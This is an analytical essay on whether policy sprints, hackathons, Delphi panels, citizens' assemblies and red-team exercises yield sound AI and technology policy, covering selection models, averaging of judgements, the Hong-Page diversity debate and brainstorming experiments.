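# Do hackathons, sprints, expert panels, citizens' assemblies and red-team exercises produce sound technology policy?

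## Five formats and three tests of a policy idea

Policy sprints, policy hackathons, Delphi panels, citizens' assemblies and red-team exercises are five ways for a group to work on a public question for a fixed time. In a sprint, an organiser calls for written proposals on one theme, with a short deadline. In a hackathon, small teams draft proposals over a few days, often for judges. In a Delphi panel, experts answer the same questions several times, anonymously, and see the group's answers between rounds. Organisers of a citizens' assembly pick its members by lottery so that they mirror the population. A red team attacks something, such as a computer system or a draft law, to find its faults. Governments, think tanks and companies have used all five for advice on artificial intelligence (AI), which can change faster than a parliament can pass a bill.

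People often cite the results of these exercises as if the format guaranteed that they were sound. On 26 September 2025 the Government of Canada (2025) announced a 30-day "national sprint" to shape its AI strategy, and the minister, Evan Solomon, promised "bold, pragmatic and actionable" recommendations five days before the sprint opened. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, mentioned red-teaming eight times. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) point out in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that the order did not settle who besides the developers should do the attacking, or how anyone should report the results. There were similar doubts about expert panels as early as 1974, when the RAND Corporation, the American research institute that invented the Delphi method, published Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), which called the method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

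### Policy sprints

Policy sprints take their name from software teams, which use "sprint" to mean a short, fixed block of work. One long-running policy version began in 2019, when a Washington think tank set out to give the next US administration 100 ready-made proposals. The think tank recounts this history in the Federation of American Scientists' *Turning big ideas into real-world impact*.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Colorado Future Systems Policy Sprint*, scheduled for late April through July 2026, shows the usual steps of a sprint. The think tank put out a call for people with policy experience and ties to the state, including former officials, university researchers, industry staff and people with first-hand knowledge of rural or wildfire-prone communities. Applicants had 350 words to describe their solution, 250 to describe the problem, and 250 to say which official has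 the power to act and what that official should do. They also described their past policy work. The Federation offered accepted applicants a staff member as guide, workshops on how policy gets made, and outside experts to review drafts. Authors were to put in three to five hours a week, or roughly 40 to 65 hours over the whole programme, and the Federation was to pay $1,500 for each published memo, however many people wrote it.

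Calls for proposals on AI follow the same pattern. The Federation of American Scientists' *Policy Sprint* on fair and trustworthy AI, with a deadline of 20 November 2025, required applicants to document one specific harm, cite their evidence correctly, address a defined government audience and disclose any use of general-purpose AI models in the drafting. Sprint organizers therefore do most of their selection when they review applications, based on a few hundred words and a CV. Editors then improve the accepted proposals. Each becomes a short memo addressed to someone who could act on it.

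Governments also use "sprint" for a fast consultation in which a task force canvasses its networks and the public writes in, as Canada did. Such a sprint may collect thousands of opinions without anyone having to write a finished proposal.

### Policy hackathons

The first hackathon took place in Calgary in June 1999, when ten programmers who worked on the free operating system OpenBSD met in a house for three days to write code. Other fields kept the short time limit but used it to produce things other than code. The Samuel Centre for Social Connectedness adapted the format after finding that its online roundtables produced conversation but little joint work. It put its fellows into teams, and its *Policy Hackathon Toolkit* (2020) came out of that change.

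*The 2nd Workshop on Hacking and Making at Time-Bounded Events* (Pe-Than and Nolte, 2019) describes events where small teams work for a set period to complete one project. These events go by many names, including "sprints", and their organisers have different aims. Some want a product, others want to teach a skill or build a community, and some want people to have fun. These differences matter when judging hackathons, since it would be unfair to mark down a training event because no minister took up its ideas.

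Sponsors usually set the questions at a policy hackathon. Cambridge Judge Business School hosted one on 14–16 May 2026, for which student organisers received almost 200 applications and offered five cases. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set one case, on matching public bodies that hold data with people who could use it. The drug company AstraZeneca set another, on how Britain could attract pharmaceutical investment and get new medicines to patients. Each case had a winner and one finalist. The winning team in AstraZeneca's case proposed, among other things, changing the scheme under which drug companies pay money back to the health service so that it would reward companies that invest in Britain. This may well be a good idea, but it also suits AstraZeneca, so readers of the results need to know who set the question.

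Teams can work very fast. At the MIT Policy Hackathon, a weekend event with hundreds of participants, two doctoral students, a paralegal and two software engineers won the housing challenge. One of the students said in *Generating the policy of tomorrow* (Provencher, 2024) that they had drafted their whole project on the American eviction crisis in "maybe an hour", and that the engineers had a working dashboard by one in the morning. Other organisers use a longer process. In a 2025 contest, the Association of Pacific Rim Universities (APRU) asked teams to expand a 300-word essay into a 1,200-word brief. APRU's *Policy Brief Prompts* (2025) divide those words among the diagnosis, the institutions involved, the intervention and the money.

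### Delphi panels and the policy Delphi

RAND researchers developed the Delphi method in the early 1950s to get reliable expert opinion where hard evidence was lacking, according to Khodyakov (2023), who directs RAND's current online version. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) lists three basic features: participants don't learn who gave which answer, the organisers control what participants learn about the previous round, and a statistic such as the median represents the group's opinion.

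The organisers pick the experts and send them a questionnaire. They summarise the replies, send the summary back with the same questions, and let people revise their answers. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires that gives special attention to outliers. Suppose twelve experts estimate how many months a regulator would need to audit a large AI model, and the middle six answers fall between six and ten. An expert who wrote 24 must then defend or change that figure, and the others see the reasons. The rounds stop when the panel agrees or when the planned number of rounds is complete.

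Anonymity keeps a loud or senior person from swaying the rest, but it also stops experts from asking each other what they meant. In the 1990s, RAND addressed this with a modified Delphi, in which at most 18 panellists give ratings, hold a moderated discussion, usually in person, and then rate again. This means they are no longer anonymous to each other. The later online version uses anonymous discussion boards instead, and organisers often add patients, carers or community activists to the experts.

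Panels tend to converge from round to round, and convergence is easy to mistake for accuracy. Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2007) think managers should use Delphi far more than they do, but warn in *Methods to Elicit Forecasts from Groups* that with a misinformed panel the method will "add only confidence to their ignorance". In most Delphi studies, the organisers write the items and the panel rates them. An optional opening round lets panellists propose their own items, but a study without one cannot produce an option that its designers never thought of.

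A policy Delphi, a variant that dates from 1969, aims instead to draw out the strongest case on each side of a contested public question. Its designers assume that expertise cannot settle such questions, so they recruit informed people from the opposing camps. Between ten and fifty people take part. They add options to the organisers' starting list, rate each option for desirability and feasibility, and rate each argument for importance and for how much they trust it. The scales have no neutral point, because a middling answer contributes little to a debate, but respondents may decline to judge. An option that many people rate as desirable but unworkable gets particular attention, since disagreement over it may lead someone to a better one. At the end, the decision-maker has a list of options with the arguments for and against each, but no recommendation.

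### Citizens' assemblies and other minipublics

"Minipublic" is the general term for a deliberative body whose members are chosen by lottery. Ieva Česnulaitytė, who studied 289 minipublics held between 1986 and 2019 for the OECD, traces the citizens' assembly to Canada. Germany's planning cell and Denmark's consensus conference are related formats.

A public authority sets the question for a citizens' assembly and usually hires an independent organiser. The organiser typically posts invitations to thousands of randomly chosen addresses, then holds a second lottery among those who accept, weighted so that the final group resembles the population in age, sex, region and often education. Members hear and question specialists and interest groups. They then talk in small groups with facilitators, draft recommendations and vote. A citizens' jury does the same with fewer people in less time. In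 a deliberative poll, researchers survey the members before and after the discussion and report how opinions changed, and the members don't draft anything together.

Outsiders tend to forget the preparation. Chwalisz, also writing for the OECD, found that among processes with known preparation times, about half needed twelve weeks or more before members first met, and nearly all needed at least five.

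### Red-team exercises and tabletop games

In the 1960s, the US military used the term "red team" for the side that played the Soviet Union against a blue team playing the United States. The term now covers activities from which an observer learns quite different things.

In AI, a red-team exercise most often means an attack on a model, and it produces evidence about that one system. The team establishes which version it will test, what safeguards that version has and what harm it is looking for, such as instructions for a weapon or biased answers. It then tries to make the model misbehave and reports what worked to people who may or may not fix the problems. Feffer and colleagues found that companies staffed these teams with hand-picked specialists, with crowds of paid workers or event visitors, or with other language models. The choice affected the findings, as crowds working under time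 limits kept returning to harms that were easy to trigger. They also compiled a list of questions that any such exercise should answer, including who sees the report and who is accountable for repairs.

Red teams can also attack a policy proposal. If a draft law required developers to register any AI model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, a red team of lawyers and engineers would ask how a firm might split one training run into two that each fall under the limit, whether a court would strike the law down, and what a developer abroad would do. The exercise produces objections and, if the drafters listen, a better draft. Of the exercises in this group, this one bears most directly on whether a policy idea is sound, because what a company learns about its chatbot from a month of red-teaming shows almost nothing about whether a law requiring red-teaming would be wise.

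In a tabletop exercise, which descends from nineteenth-century war games, players take the parts of ministers, regulators or company heads. A facilitator describes an invented crisis, such as an AI system shutting down a payments network, and adds new events as the players decide what to do. The exercise need not involve an attacker. Afterwards everyone discusses what went wrong, and the organisers learn where plans have gaps and which people did not know whom to call.

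### How long "rapid" is

Officials describe both weekend-long and six-month processes as rapid. The table gives typical sizes and lengths. The figures for assemblies and juries are averages from Česnulaitytė, and the assembly averages come from only six cases, in Canada and Ireland.

| Format | Typical size | Typical length |
|---|---|---|
| Policy sprint | Individual authors or small groups; ten memos from one AI sprint | 4 to 12 weeks, a few hours a week |
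| Policy hackathon | Dozens to hundreds of people in small teams | A weekend to about ten days |
| Delphi panel | 5 to 20 experts | Two to four rounds, commonly over weeks or months |
| Policy Delphi | 10 to 50 informed advocates | Three to five rounds, after a month or more to write the first questionnaire |
| Citizens' assembly | 90 people | 18.8 days of meetings over 47 weeks |
| Citizens' jury or panel | 34 people | 4.1 days of meetings over 5 weeks |
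| Red team on an AI system | A few specialists, or a large crowd | A fixed slot for crowds; open-ended for specialists |
| Tabletop exercise | A roomful of players | A few hours to a few days |

A citizens' jury may meet for only four days, not much longer than a hackathon, but those days are spread over five weeks and follow twelve weeks of preparation. The authority therefore waits about four months for its advice. A full citizens' assembly is not rapid either, but it belongs in this comparison because governments weigh it against the faster formats when they decide how to consult.

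### Quality, diversity and adoption

A proposal has quality if it gets the problem right, could be carried out and survives informed objections. Usually a panel of judges rates proposals with a scoring sheet, so the result depends heavily on the criteria. APRU told its judges to reward insight that is not obvious, a fluent grasp of the people and incentives involved, a design that institutions would take up, and realism about data, timing and money. These criteria are sensible, but none requires judges to check the facts, so a confident team with a wrong diagnosis could score well on all four. Scores mean more when several judges work separately, do not know who wrote what, and roughly agree. Having critics attack the proposal is a harsher test. Carrying out the policy would be the most convincing test, but few proposals get that far, and by then many other things have changed too.

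People often confuse two measures of diversity. The first is how the participants' ages, countries, professions and incomes compare with those of the population the policy would affect. One of MIT's organisers told MIT News that they encourage participants to team up across countries, ages and backgrounds. A short deadline works against this kind of diversity. The Canadian law scholar Teresa Scassa argues in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that a sprint favours people with time and resources over small businesses, civil society groups and anyone with a full workload.

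The other measurement is of variety among the proposals. A researcher merges the duplicates, counts the distinct ideas that remain, and assesses how much they differ. This can't replace measuring variety among the participants, or the reverse, because a varied group can settle on a single idea within an hour, and twenty economists from one university may produce twenty different ones. More variety is not always the goal, since a conventional Delphi panel is designed to narrow the range of answers and a policy Delphi to keep it wide.

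Adoption is what decision-makers later did with a proposal, whether they carried it out, changed it, rejected it or ignored it, so measuring it requires following up. For citizens' assemblies, DemocracyNext's *After the Assembly* recommends that the authority publish a formal response with reasons for each refusal, then report on progress after three months and every six months after that. Without such a record, a researcher has to search laws and budgets for traces of an idea and guess where they came from.

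Adoption is easier to see than quality, but it is a poor measure of it, because ministers weigh an idea's merit alongside cost, timing and what they already wanted to do. Suppose a ministry holds a hackathon on students who hand in essays written by AI. One team proposes that every school buy software that detects machine-written text. The minister needs an announcement by Friday and the software is already for sale, so the ministry adopts the plan. Over the next year the software wrongly flags hundreds of pupils, many of them writing in a second language. Another team had proposed moving part of each grade to supervised writing and short oral exams. Teachers who had tried this found that it worked, but it needed talks with the unions and money in next year's budget, and nobody in the ministry read past the first page of the proposal. Judged by adoption alone, the first team's idea would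 rank above the second's.

### What would have happened anyway

Even if an event produces a good idea and a government adopts it, this proves little about the event unless we know the counterfactual, or what would have happened otherwise. Officials may already have drafted the measure, or its author might have emailed it to them anyway.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Democratizing the policymaking process* makes a typical claim of this kind. It says that more than 200 ideas from the Federation's programme "inspired" more than $2.6 billion in federal investment, eight federal initiatives and four executive actions. These may be real achievements, but the Federation does not separate the ideas that officials used from those they didn't, and "inspired" could describe a memo that became a budget line or one that agreed with a decision already being made.

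Suppose a sprint produces 50 memos and the government acts on five. If officials were already drafting four of those five measures, the sprint changed one decision, though the organiser can truthfully announce that the government acted on five memos. A fair count therefore starts with every proposal, including forgotten ones, and subtracts those the government would have adopted anyway. The second step is much harder. Researchers can ask officials for drafts dated before the event, or check whether proposals that narrowly missed selection did worse than those selected.

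The same question applies to quality, because a team that wrote a strong brief in a weekend might have done better if its members had worked separately. Experimenters test this by comparing the team with a nominal group, in which the same number of people work alone for the same time and the researchers pool their ideas afterwards. If the pooled ideas are as good as the team's, talking did not improve them, though it may have helped the participants in other ways.

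### Generating, choosing and legitimising

Comparisons between formats go wrong when they ignore what each was for. Hackathons and sprints are mostly for generating ideas, so their best few proposals matter far more than the average. An event that produces forty ideas has done well if two are new and sound and somebody can pick them out, even if the other thirty-eight are poor.

Selecting good ideas is a separate task. Delphi panels rate proposals, hackathon judges award prizes, assemblies vote, and red teams help by eliminating proposals that fail under attack. To judge how well a group chose, a researcher needs to see the proposals it rejected, which organisers seldom publish.

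The remaining job is to give a decision public legitimacy, so that people who dislike the result still accept that the process was fair. Of the five formats, a citizens' assembly has the strongest claim to legitimacy, because anyone could have been invited. None of the three tests measures legitimacy directly, but a survey of the wider public could measure it if it included people who opposed the decision.

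A format that does one of these jobs can easily get credit for another. A sprint that draws thousands of submissions has gathered views from people who had the time to write, so a minister who cites the number as public support is treating volunteers as a random sample of the public. A citizens' assembly may give a recommendation real public standing, but its members may have chosen from a list that lacked the best option, because the experts who briefed them drew up the list.

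## Theory: when more people and less time should help

A ministry that wants a plan for AI in schools by the end of the month could give one careful team the whole month, or invite thirty teams for a weekend and keep the best entry. Under some conditions, the weekend should produce the better plan. Much depends on whether anyone can pick out the best entry, and on how discussion changes people's ideas.

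### The best of many tries

Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, treat each new idea as a random draw from a pool of good and bad ones. In their model, the quality of the chosen idea depends on the number of ideas, their average quality, how much their quality varies, and how well the group recognises the best one.

Suppose ideas are independent and their quality follows a normal distribution (the bell curve). The best of ten ideas will then be, on average, 1.54 standard deviations better than the mean idea, and the best of thirty will be 2.04 better, according to *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. The standard deviation measures how widely ideas vary in quality. Each extra idea raises the expected best by less than the one before.

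Judges have to rely on their scores because they can't observe an idea's true quality. Let r be the correlation between scores and quality, where r = 1 is perfect judging and r = 0 is no better than chance. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a paper on language models as judges, gives a formula for the winner's quality in terms of r. If quality and scores both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an idea with a score of s has an expected quality of r × s, because high scores are partly luck. The top score among n ideas averages 1.54 or 2.04, as before, so the winner's expected quality is r × 1.54 or r × 2.04.

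| Number of ideas | Best idea, with perfect judging | Winner's expected quality at r = 0.3 | Winner's expected quality at r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 0.61 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.50 |

When poor judges (r = 0.3) choose from thirty ideas, the winner is on average 0.61 standard deviations better than the mean idea, which puts it ahead of about 73% of ideas. When better judges (r = 0.6) choose from ten, the winner averages 0.92, ahead of about 82%. The organiser would need nearly 600 ideas to match that with the poor judges. An r of 0.3 isn't too pessimistic, since the correlation between groups' rankings of their own ideas and independent ratings was below 0.2 in an experiment by Girotra and colleagues.

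Organisers can raise r by having more people read each idea. If one judge's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with true quality and the judges make independent mistakes, the average of six judges' scores has a correlation of about 0.61. If there is time for sixty readings, having one judge read each of sixty ideas gives a winner with an expected quality of 0.70, while having six judges read each of ten ideas gives 0.94. The gain is smaller if the judges share a bias, such as a preference for ideas that involve an app.

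Noise also inflates the winner's score. In the contest with thirty ideas and poor judges, the winner's score is on average 2.04 standard deviations above the mean, but its quality is only 0.61 above. A prizewinner's marks are therefore not proof of its quality. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) derives the worst case of this bias for several kinds of noise.

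The quality of policy ideas may not be normally distributed, and the ideas may not be independent. Extra entries add more than the table shows if a few proposals are far better than the rest, and less if the entries resemble each other. Suppose thirty teams all take the same approach, and the merit of that approach accounts for half the variance in quality. The expected quality of the best idea then falls from 2.04 to 1.44, which is lower than for the best of ten independent ideas. Coarse marking also reduces the benefit of extra entries, because a five-point scale produces ties that somebody has to break.

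Lu and Smits (2026) prove in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* that if an organiser accepts a fixed share of entries, less noise in the judging gives a better set of winners whatever the distribution, not only for a bell curve. With a fixed pass mark instead, noisier judging can raise the average quality of the entries that pass, even while the losses from mistakes grow. The average quality of a sprint's published memos is therefore a poor guide to how well its reviewers chose.

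On this model, an open call for proposals should work well if it attracts varied entries and the organiser spends heavily on reading them. Hackathons look weaker, because a few judges often hear every pitch in one afternoon. Large calls can also overwhelm their judges. *Crowding-Out or Crowding-In* reports that IBM once had 50 managers spend several weeks on 50,000 employee ideas, an average of 1,000 per manager if each idea was read only once.

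### Averaging judgements

Some questions call for a number or a rating, and here a group can gain without anyone picking a winner. Suppose three experts estimate what percentage of AI companies would obey a voluntary reporting rule. They say 20, 40 and 60, and the truth turns out to be 50. Their average is 40, so the squared error of the average is 100. The experts' own squared errors are 900, 100 and 100, which average 366.7. The spread of the estimates, meaning their average squared distance from 40, is 266.7. The three figures always fit together in the same way:

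squared error of the average = average squared error − spread

100 = 366.7 − 266.7

This is because each expert's error is the difference between the expert's estimate and the group average plus the difference between the group average and the truth. When these errors are squared and averaged, the cross terms cancel because the experts' differences from the group average add up to zero. The group average's squared error therefore can't exceed the experts' average squared error. The group average may still be no closer to the truth than the best expert, and here two of the three experts were just as close.

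Disagreement helps a panel when its members err in different directions, but more disagreement does not always make a panel better. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, points out that nobody can change the spread while holding the average error fixed, because both are calculated from the same estimates. If the expert who said 20 had said 0, the spread would have more than doubled, to 622, and the average would have been further from the truth, at 33. If the same expert had said 50, the spread would have shrunk to 67 and the average would have been exactly right.

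Averaging experts' estimates does not remove a bias they share. Suppose every expert relies on the same industry survey, which is 10 points too low, and each also makes an independent error with a standard deviation of 20 points. The expected squared error of the average is then 10² + 20²/n, where n is the number of experts. This is 500 for one expert, 180 for five and 120 for twenty, and it stays above 100 however many are added. Adding one person who had not seen the survey, and who made only the independent error, would improve the panel of twenty more than adding ten who had seen it.

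In a Delphi panel, anonymity should help keep experts' errors independent. If everyone edged towards a famous professor's figure, twenty experts would be worth not much more than one. Feedback can make a panel more united without making its average more accurate. Suppose three experts estimate 20, 40 and 60 when the truth is 50. They see that the median is 40, and each moves halfway towards it, to 30, 40 and 50. Each is now at least as close to the truth as before, but the group average is still 40. Feedback improves the average only if people who are far off move more than people who are nearly right, and experts can't tell from the median alone which they are. Sharing reasons might help. If the expert who said 20 learns that a similar rule in another industry got half the firms to comply, and moves to 50 while the others stay at 40 and 60, the average is exactly right.

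Delphi panels should therefore do best on questions whose answers can eventually be checked, when the experts have different sources of information and must give reasons. They should also be good at scoring other people's proposals, since averaging raises r. They are a poor way to invent proposals, because a licensing scheme and a liability law can't be averaged.

### What talking costs

Pooling people's thoughts can be useful, but over decades psychologists have found reasons not to do it by putting people in a room together. Girotra and colleagues connect several of these reasons to their model.

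The simplest loss comes from waiting one's turn. Four people in a half-hour discussion share 30 minutes of speaking time, but they would have 120 minutes between them if they spent that half hour writing alone. People also forget ideas while they wait, or decide it is too late to raise them. The loss gets worse as the group grows.

Fear of judgement makes people keep quiet about ideas that might sound foolish. This probably does more harm than losing the same number of ordinary ideas, because strange ideas widen the range, and a contest for the single best idea depends on range. Pressure to agree narrows the range further. Free riding, where people work less hard because only the group gets the credit, can lower both the number of ideas and their average quality.

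Groups also dwell on what everyone already knows. Suppose four people discuss a draft rule, and each has a 30% chance of mentioning any relevant fact they know. A fact that all four know has a 76% chance of coming up. A fact that only one of them knows, such as that small clinics can't afford the audit the rule requires, has a 30% chance. The group grows more confident as it hears the common facts repeated. It may never hear the fact that should have changed its mind, and so it acts as if its members all knew the same things.

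Advocates of brainstorming reply that people in a room build on each other's ideas. They may, but such ideas also tend to resemble each other, which is a disadvantage when the aim is to find the best of many attempts. Yahosseini and Moussaïd (2020), in *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains*, compared people who each improve on the last person's answer with people who work separately and submit their best. Which method did better depended on the solvers' skill and the complexity of the problem. Kavadias and Sommer, whom Girotra and colleagues cite, argue that laboratory tasks are too simple to show how discussion can help with hard problems. This seems a fair objection for policy, where a lawyer may spot in a minute that an engineer's plan is illegal, but it supports talking at some point more than it supports talking from the start.

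Girotra and colleagues expected the best results from a hybrid, in which people work alone first and then meet. They also suspected that people judge an idea more accurately if they weren't present when it was developed. A hackathon team that starts with a group discussion and then picks its favourite idea from it gets neither advantage. Authors in a sprint avoid most of these losses, though they may also miss what a lawyer could contribute.

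Experts in a Delphi panel don't have to wait to speak and have little to fear, but anonymity also lets them tick boxes without thinking. Citizens' assemblies use facilitators and small tables so that quiet members speak. Because all members hear the same speakers, they share much of what they know about the subject, and the facts that only one member has tend to come from that person's own life. Facilitators who ask for those facts directly should get more from the group. Objecting takes less courage in a red-team exercise because finding fault is the job.

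### The case for lay diversity

The best-known argument for including ordinary people is that variety can matter more than ability. It rests on Hong and Page's 2004 paper, *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They simulated a search for the highest value among 2,000 points on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem solver is a rule with three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11. It tries each step length in turn, moves ahead by that many points if the value there is higher, and stops when none of the three leads to a higher value. In a team, each solver starts where the previous one stopped, and the search ends when none of them can improve on the current point.

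With step lengths of up to 12, there are 1,320 possible solvers. Teams of the ten best averaged 92.56, and teams of ten random solvers averaged 94.53. The best solvers had similar rules, so they got stuck in the same places, while a random team could continue when one member got stuck. The advantage halved when the teams had twenty members. Picking at random also gave up little ability, because the solvers were nearly equal. In one run that Hong and Page describe, the best solver scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3.

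Hong and Page then proved a theorem meant to explain the result. It assumes that no solver always finds the best answer, that whenever one solver gets stuck another can improve on its answer, and that there is a single best solver. If the groups are large enough, a random group then beats a group of the best individual solvers.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore uses this idea to argue for democracy. She reasons that nobody knows which problems a country will face, so nobody can know in advance whose way of thinking it will need, and the easiest way to get enough variety is to include everyone. Where that is impractical, she favours choosing representatives at random. Her argument is one of the main theoretical defences of citizens' assemblies as a way to reach good answers, as well as a fair procedure.

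The mathematician Abigail Thompson replied in *Does Diversity Trump Ability* (2014) that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. She gives an example with six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws almost certainly produce a group containing all six, who by assumption always find the answer together. Picking the best fifty solvers from 10,000 throws produces fifty copies of the single best solver, who by assumption do no better than one. The varied group wins only because the other group consists of clones. The theorem doesn't apply to an employer choosing between twenty top applicants and twenty random ones, because the applicants aren't clones.

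Thompson also reran the simulation with teams that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure. These teams did worse than the median random team, which suggests that the random teams' advantage came from randomness rather than diversity. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, a reply to Thompson, rejects most of her criticisms as incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, but accepts that her point about randomness has value. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which replicates Hong and Page's models, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models can't reliably show when.

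Romaniega extends the criticism by proving an opposite theorem from slightly different assumptions. He lets members disagree and has one member of the varied group make one mistake. That group can then get stuck in a loop, with one person undoing another's improvement, while a less varied but more reliable group always finds the answer. He doesn't think this theorem describes politics either. He argues that the conclusion comes from the assumptions, and that Landemore's version depends on people never making a solution worse.

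The assumption that everyone agrees on what counts as a better answer is probably the hardest to accept for policy. Members of an assembly on AI in hiring may disagree about how much privacy to give up for fewer biased decisions, and searching for better solutions will not settle that. Hong and Page also distinguish differences in identity from differences in how people solve problems, and warn that groups with diverse identities often have more conflict and less trust. A lottery balanced by age and region guarantees only differences in identity.

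The argument holds in a modest form. A mixed group helps if some members can see a way forward that the others can't, and the others recognise it when they hear it. Patients can tell a panel of engineers that nobody reads the consent form, but they are less likely to improve the clause that defines a "high-risk system". *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making* similarly summarises earlier research as showing that diversity matters more for estimates and ability matters more for hard technical problems. Assemblies should therefore be better at finding problems with a policy and weighing what people value than at drafting rules.

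How organisers distribute different kinds of people across teams also matters. *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* (Gomez and Lazer, 2019) reports simulations in which mixing people of different abilities always helped. Mixing people with different knowledge, however, was worse in the long run than keeping similar people together, because it reduced variety across the whole population. A hackathon that puts one lawyer, one coder and one economist in every team may end up with thirty similar teams. This may not matter much over a single weekend, but it could over a series of events.

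### Deadlines and the organiser's question

None of these models includes a time limit. Hong and Page's solvers continue until nobody can improve the answer, whereas a hackathon ends at a deadline. If time runs out after each member has had one turn, the group loses the later rounds, in which members who think differently can get each other unstuck. A short deadline should therefore reduce the benefit of a diverse team more than that of a capable one.

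Short deadlines attract more entrants, because more people will give up a weekend than six months. In the best-of-many model, tripling the entries from 10 to 30 raises the expected quality of the winning entry by 0.50 standard deviations if the judges are perfect, but by only 0.15 if r is 0.3. With r at 0.3, if the rush lowers the average entry's quality by more than 0.15 standard deviations, the organiser would have done better with ten slower entries. People in a hurry also tend to choose the same obvious ideas, which makes the entries more alike.

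A short deadline does less harm when the participants already have the knowledge they need. Ten people who have spent years on procurement law can write a good procurement proposal in two days, while ten bright students will have to guess how long a tender takes. Short formats should suit questions that need a new combination of things people already know. They should do badly if the answer depends on a fact that someone has to go and find, such as how many public bodies use a particular AI system.

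The organiser's question limits the possible results. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, note that pollsters choose how to frame a question, and that even in a deliberative poll the participants debate a preset list of options. If a ministry asks thirty teams what a licence for AI developers should require, it will get thirty licence designs. If the best policy is instead to make developers pay for the harm they cause, without a licence, no team will propose it, and a larger prize won't help. In the averaging model, a slanted question has the same effect as the faulty industry survey because it biases everyone in the same direction.

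A broad question, such as "How should the government find out about dangerous AI systems early?", would bring in more varied proposals, but judges would have to compare a licence with a whistleblower fund and a new laboratory, and r would probably fall. A sensible compromise is to ask broadly, sort the answers into types, and have judges compare proposals of the same type before they compare the winners. A weekend event doesn't have time for this, but sprints and policy Delphis can do it more easily. An assembly could spend its first meeting on whether the authority asked the right question, if the authority is willing to change it.

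## Controlled experiments on group ideas and group judgement

Psychologists have compared groups that talk together with people working alone since 1958, and several have used policy questions. Researchers typically assign people at random to one arrangement or the other and count the ideas. Fewer have had judges rate the ideas, and fewer still have checked whether a group can tell which of its own ideas are good. Other experiments, mostly on Delphi panels, measure how close a group's estimate comes to a known answer.

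### Talking groups against people working alone

The advertising executive Alex Osborn, who popularised brainstorming, claimed that the average person could think of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. His rules were to aim for quantity, welcome wild ideas, build on other people's suggestions and hold back criticism. In 1958, Taylor, Berry and Block tested the claim by having people follow these rules for 12 minutes, either alone or in groups of four. They pooled the ideas of people who had worked alone into sets of four, counting repeated ideas only once. These nominal groups produced nearly twice as many different ideas as the groups that had worked together.

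*Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 experiments of this kind. Nominal groups did better in 18, and the other four, all with two-person groups, found no difference. Diehl and Stroebe then ran four experiments with students in Tübingen, Germany, to find out why nominal groups usually did better.

The first experiment tested free riding. Forty-eight schoolboys had 15 minutes to suggest ways to improve relations between Germans and the country's "guest workers". The researchers told half of them that they would compare each boy's output with someone else's, and the other half that they would pool the output of four boys. Boys who expected a personal comparison produced more ideas, as the free-riding explanation predicts. But expecting a comparison affected output much less than whether the boys talked to each other.

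| Condition | Different ideas per four people | Good ideas per four people |
|---|---|---|
| Talking, personal comparison | 32.33 | 3.00 |
| Talking, pooled comparison | 23.66 | 2.00 |
| Alone, personal comparison | 84.33 | 13.33 |
| Alone, pooled comparison | 64.66 | 5.66 |

A research assistant rated each idea for originality and feasibility on five-point scales. An idea counted as good if it got the top mark on one scale and at least the second-best on the other. About 9% of the ideas were good in three of the four conditions, and about 16% in the fourth. Average ratings did not differ significantly, so the boys who worked alone had more good ideas mainly because they had more ideas. Diehl and Stroebe then decided that rating quality wasn't worth the effort, and they measured only quantity in their other three experiments.

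The second experiment tested the effect of fear of judgement. Thirty-six psychology students worked alone on topics such as how to reduce the number of guest workers or improve life in the suburbs. Some believed that judges were listening behind a one-way mirror, and others that teachers would show a video of them in class. Depending on the topic, these students produced 37% to 56% fewer ideas than students without an audience. In a third experiment, an audience reduced output only when people expected to be assessed individually. If the same holds at a hackathon, judges who assess individuals as they work will do more harm than judges who score the team.

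Waiting for a turn was the main problem. In the fourth experiment, 60 psychology students suggested ways to reduce unemployment in Germany. Some sat in separate rooms with lights that showed when one of the other three members of their group was speaking. In one version, they could hear the others through earphones and could speak only when nobody else was speaking. In another, they had to wait in the same way but couldn't hear the others. In a third, they could ignore the lights.

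Four people talking face to face produced 55.67 different ideas on average, while four working alone produced 106.00 between them. When people sat in separate rooms and had to wait for lights before speaking, they produced 37.67 ideas if they could hear the others and 45.67 if they couldn't. Those who could ignore the lights produced 102.67. Having to wait cut output by about half even when people had no one to listen to or impress.

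A shortage of speaking time doesn't fully explain this, because talk filled only 73% of the session in the face-to-face groups. Diehl and Stroebe suspected that people can hold only a few ideas in mind, so someone who is waiting to speak stops having new ones. *Why brainstorming in groups impairs creativity* describes a later theory along these lines, which treats having ideas as a search through memory. It also suggests that people can get some stimulation from each other's ideas if they exchange them without taking turns, for instance on computers.

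Psychologists who later pooled the brainstorming experiments found that talking groups produced fewer and worse ideas than the same number of people working alone. The loss was larger when groups were bigger, when an experimenter stayed in the room, and when people spoke their ideas into a recorder instead of writing them. The psychologists attributed the loss more to social pressure than to turn-taking. Comparing results across laboratories separates these causes less well than an experiment that switches turn-taking on and off, but both explanations support having people write before they talk.

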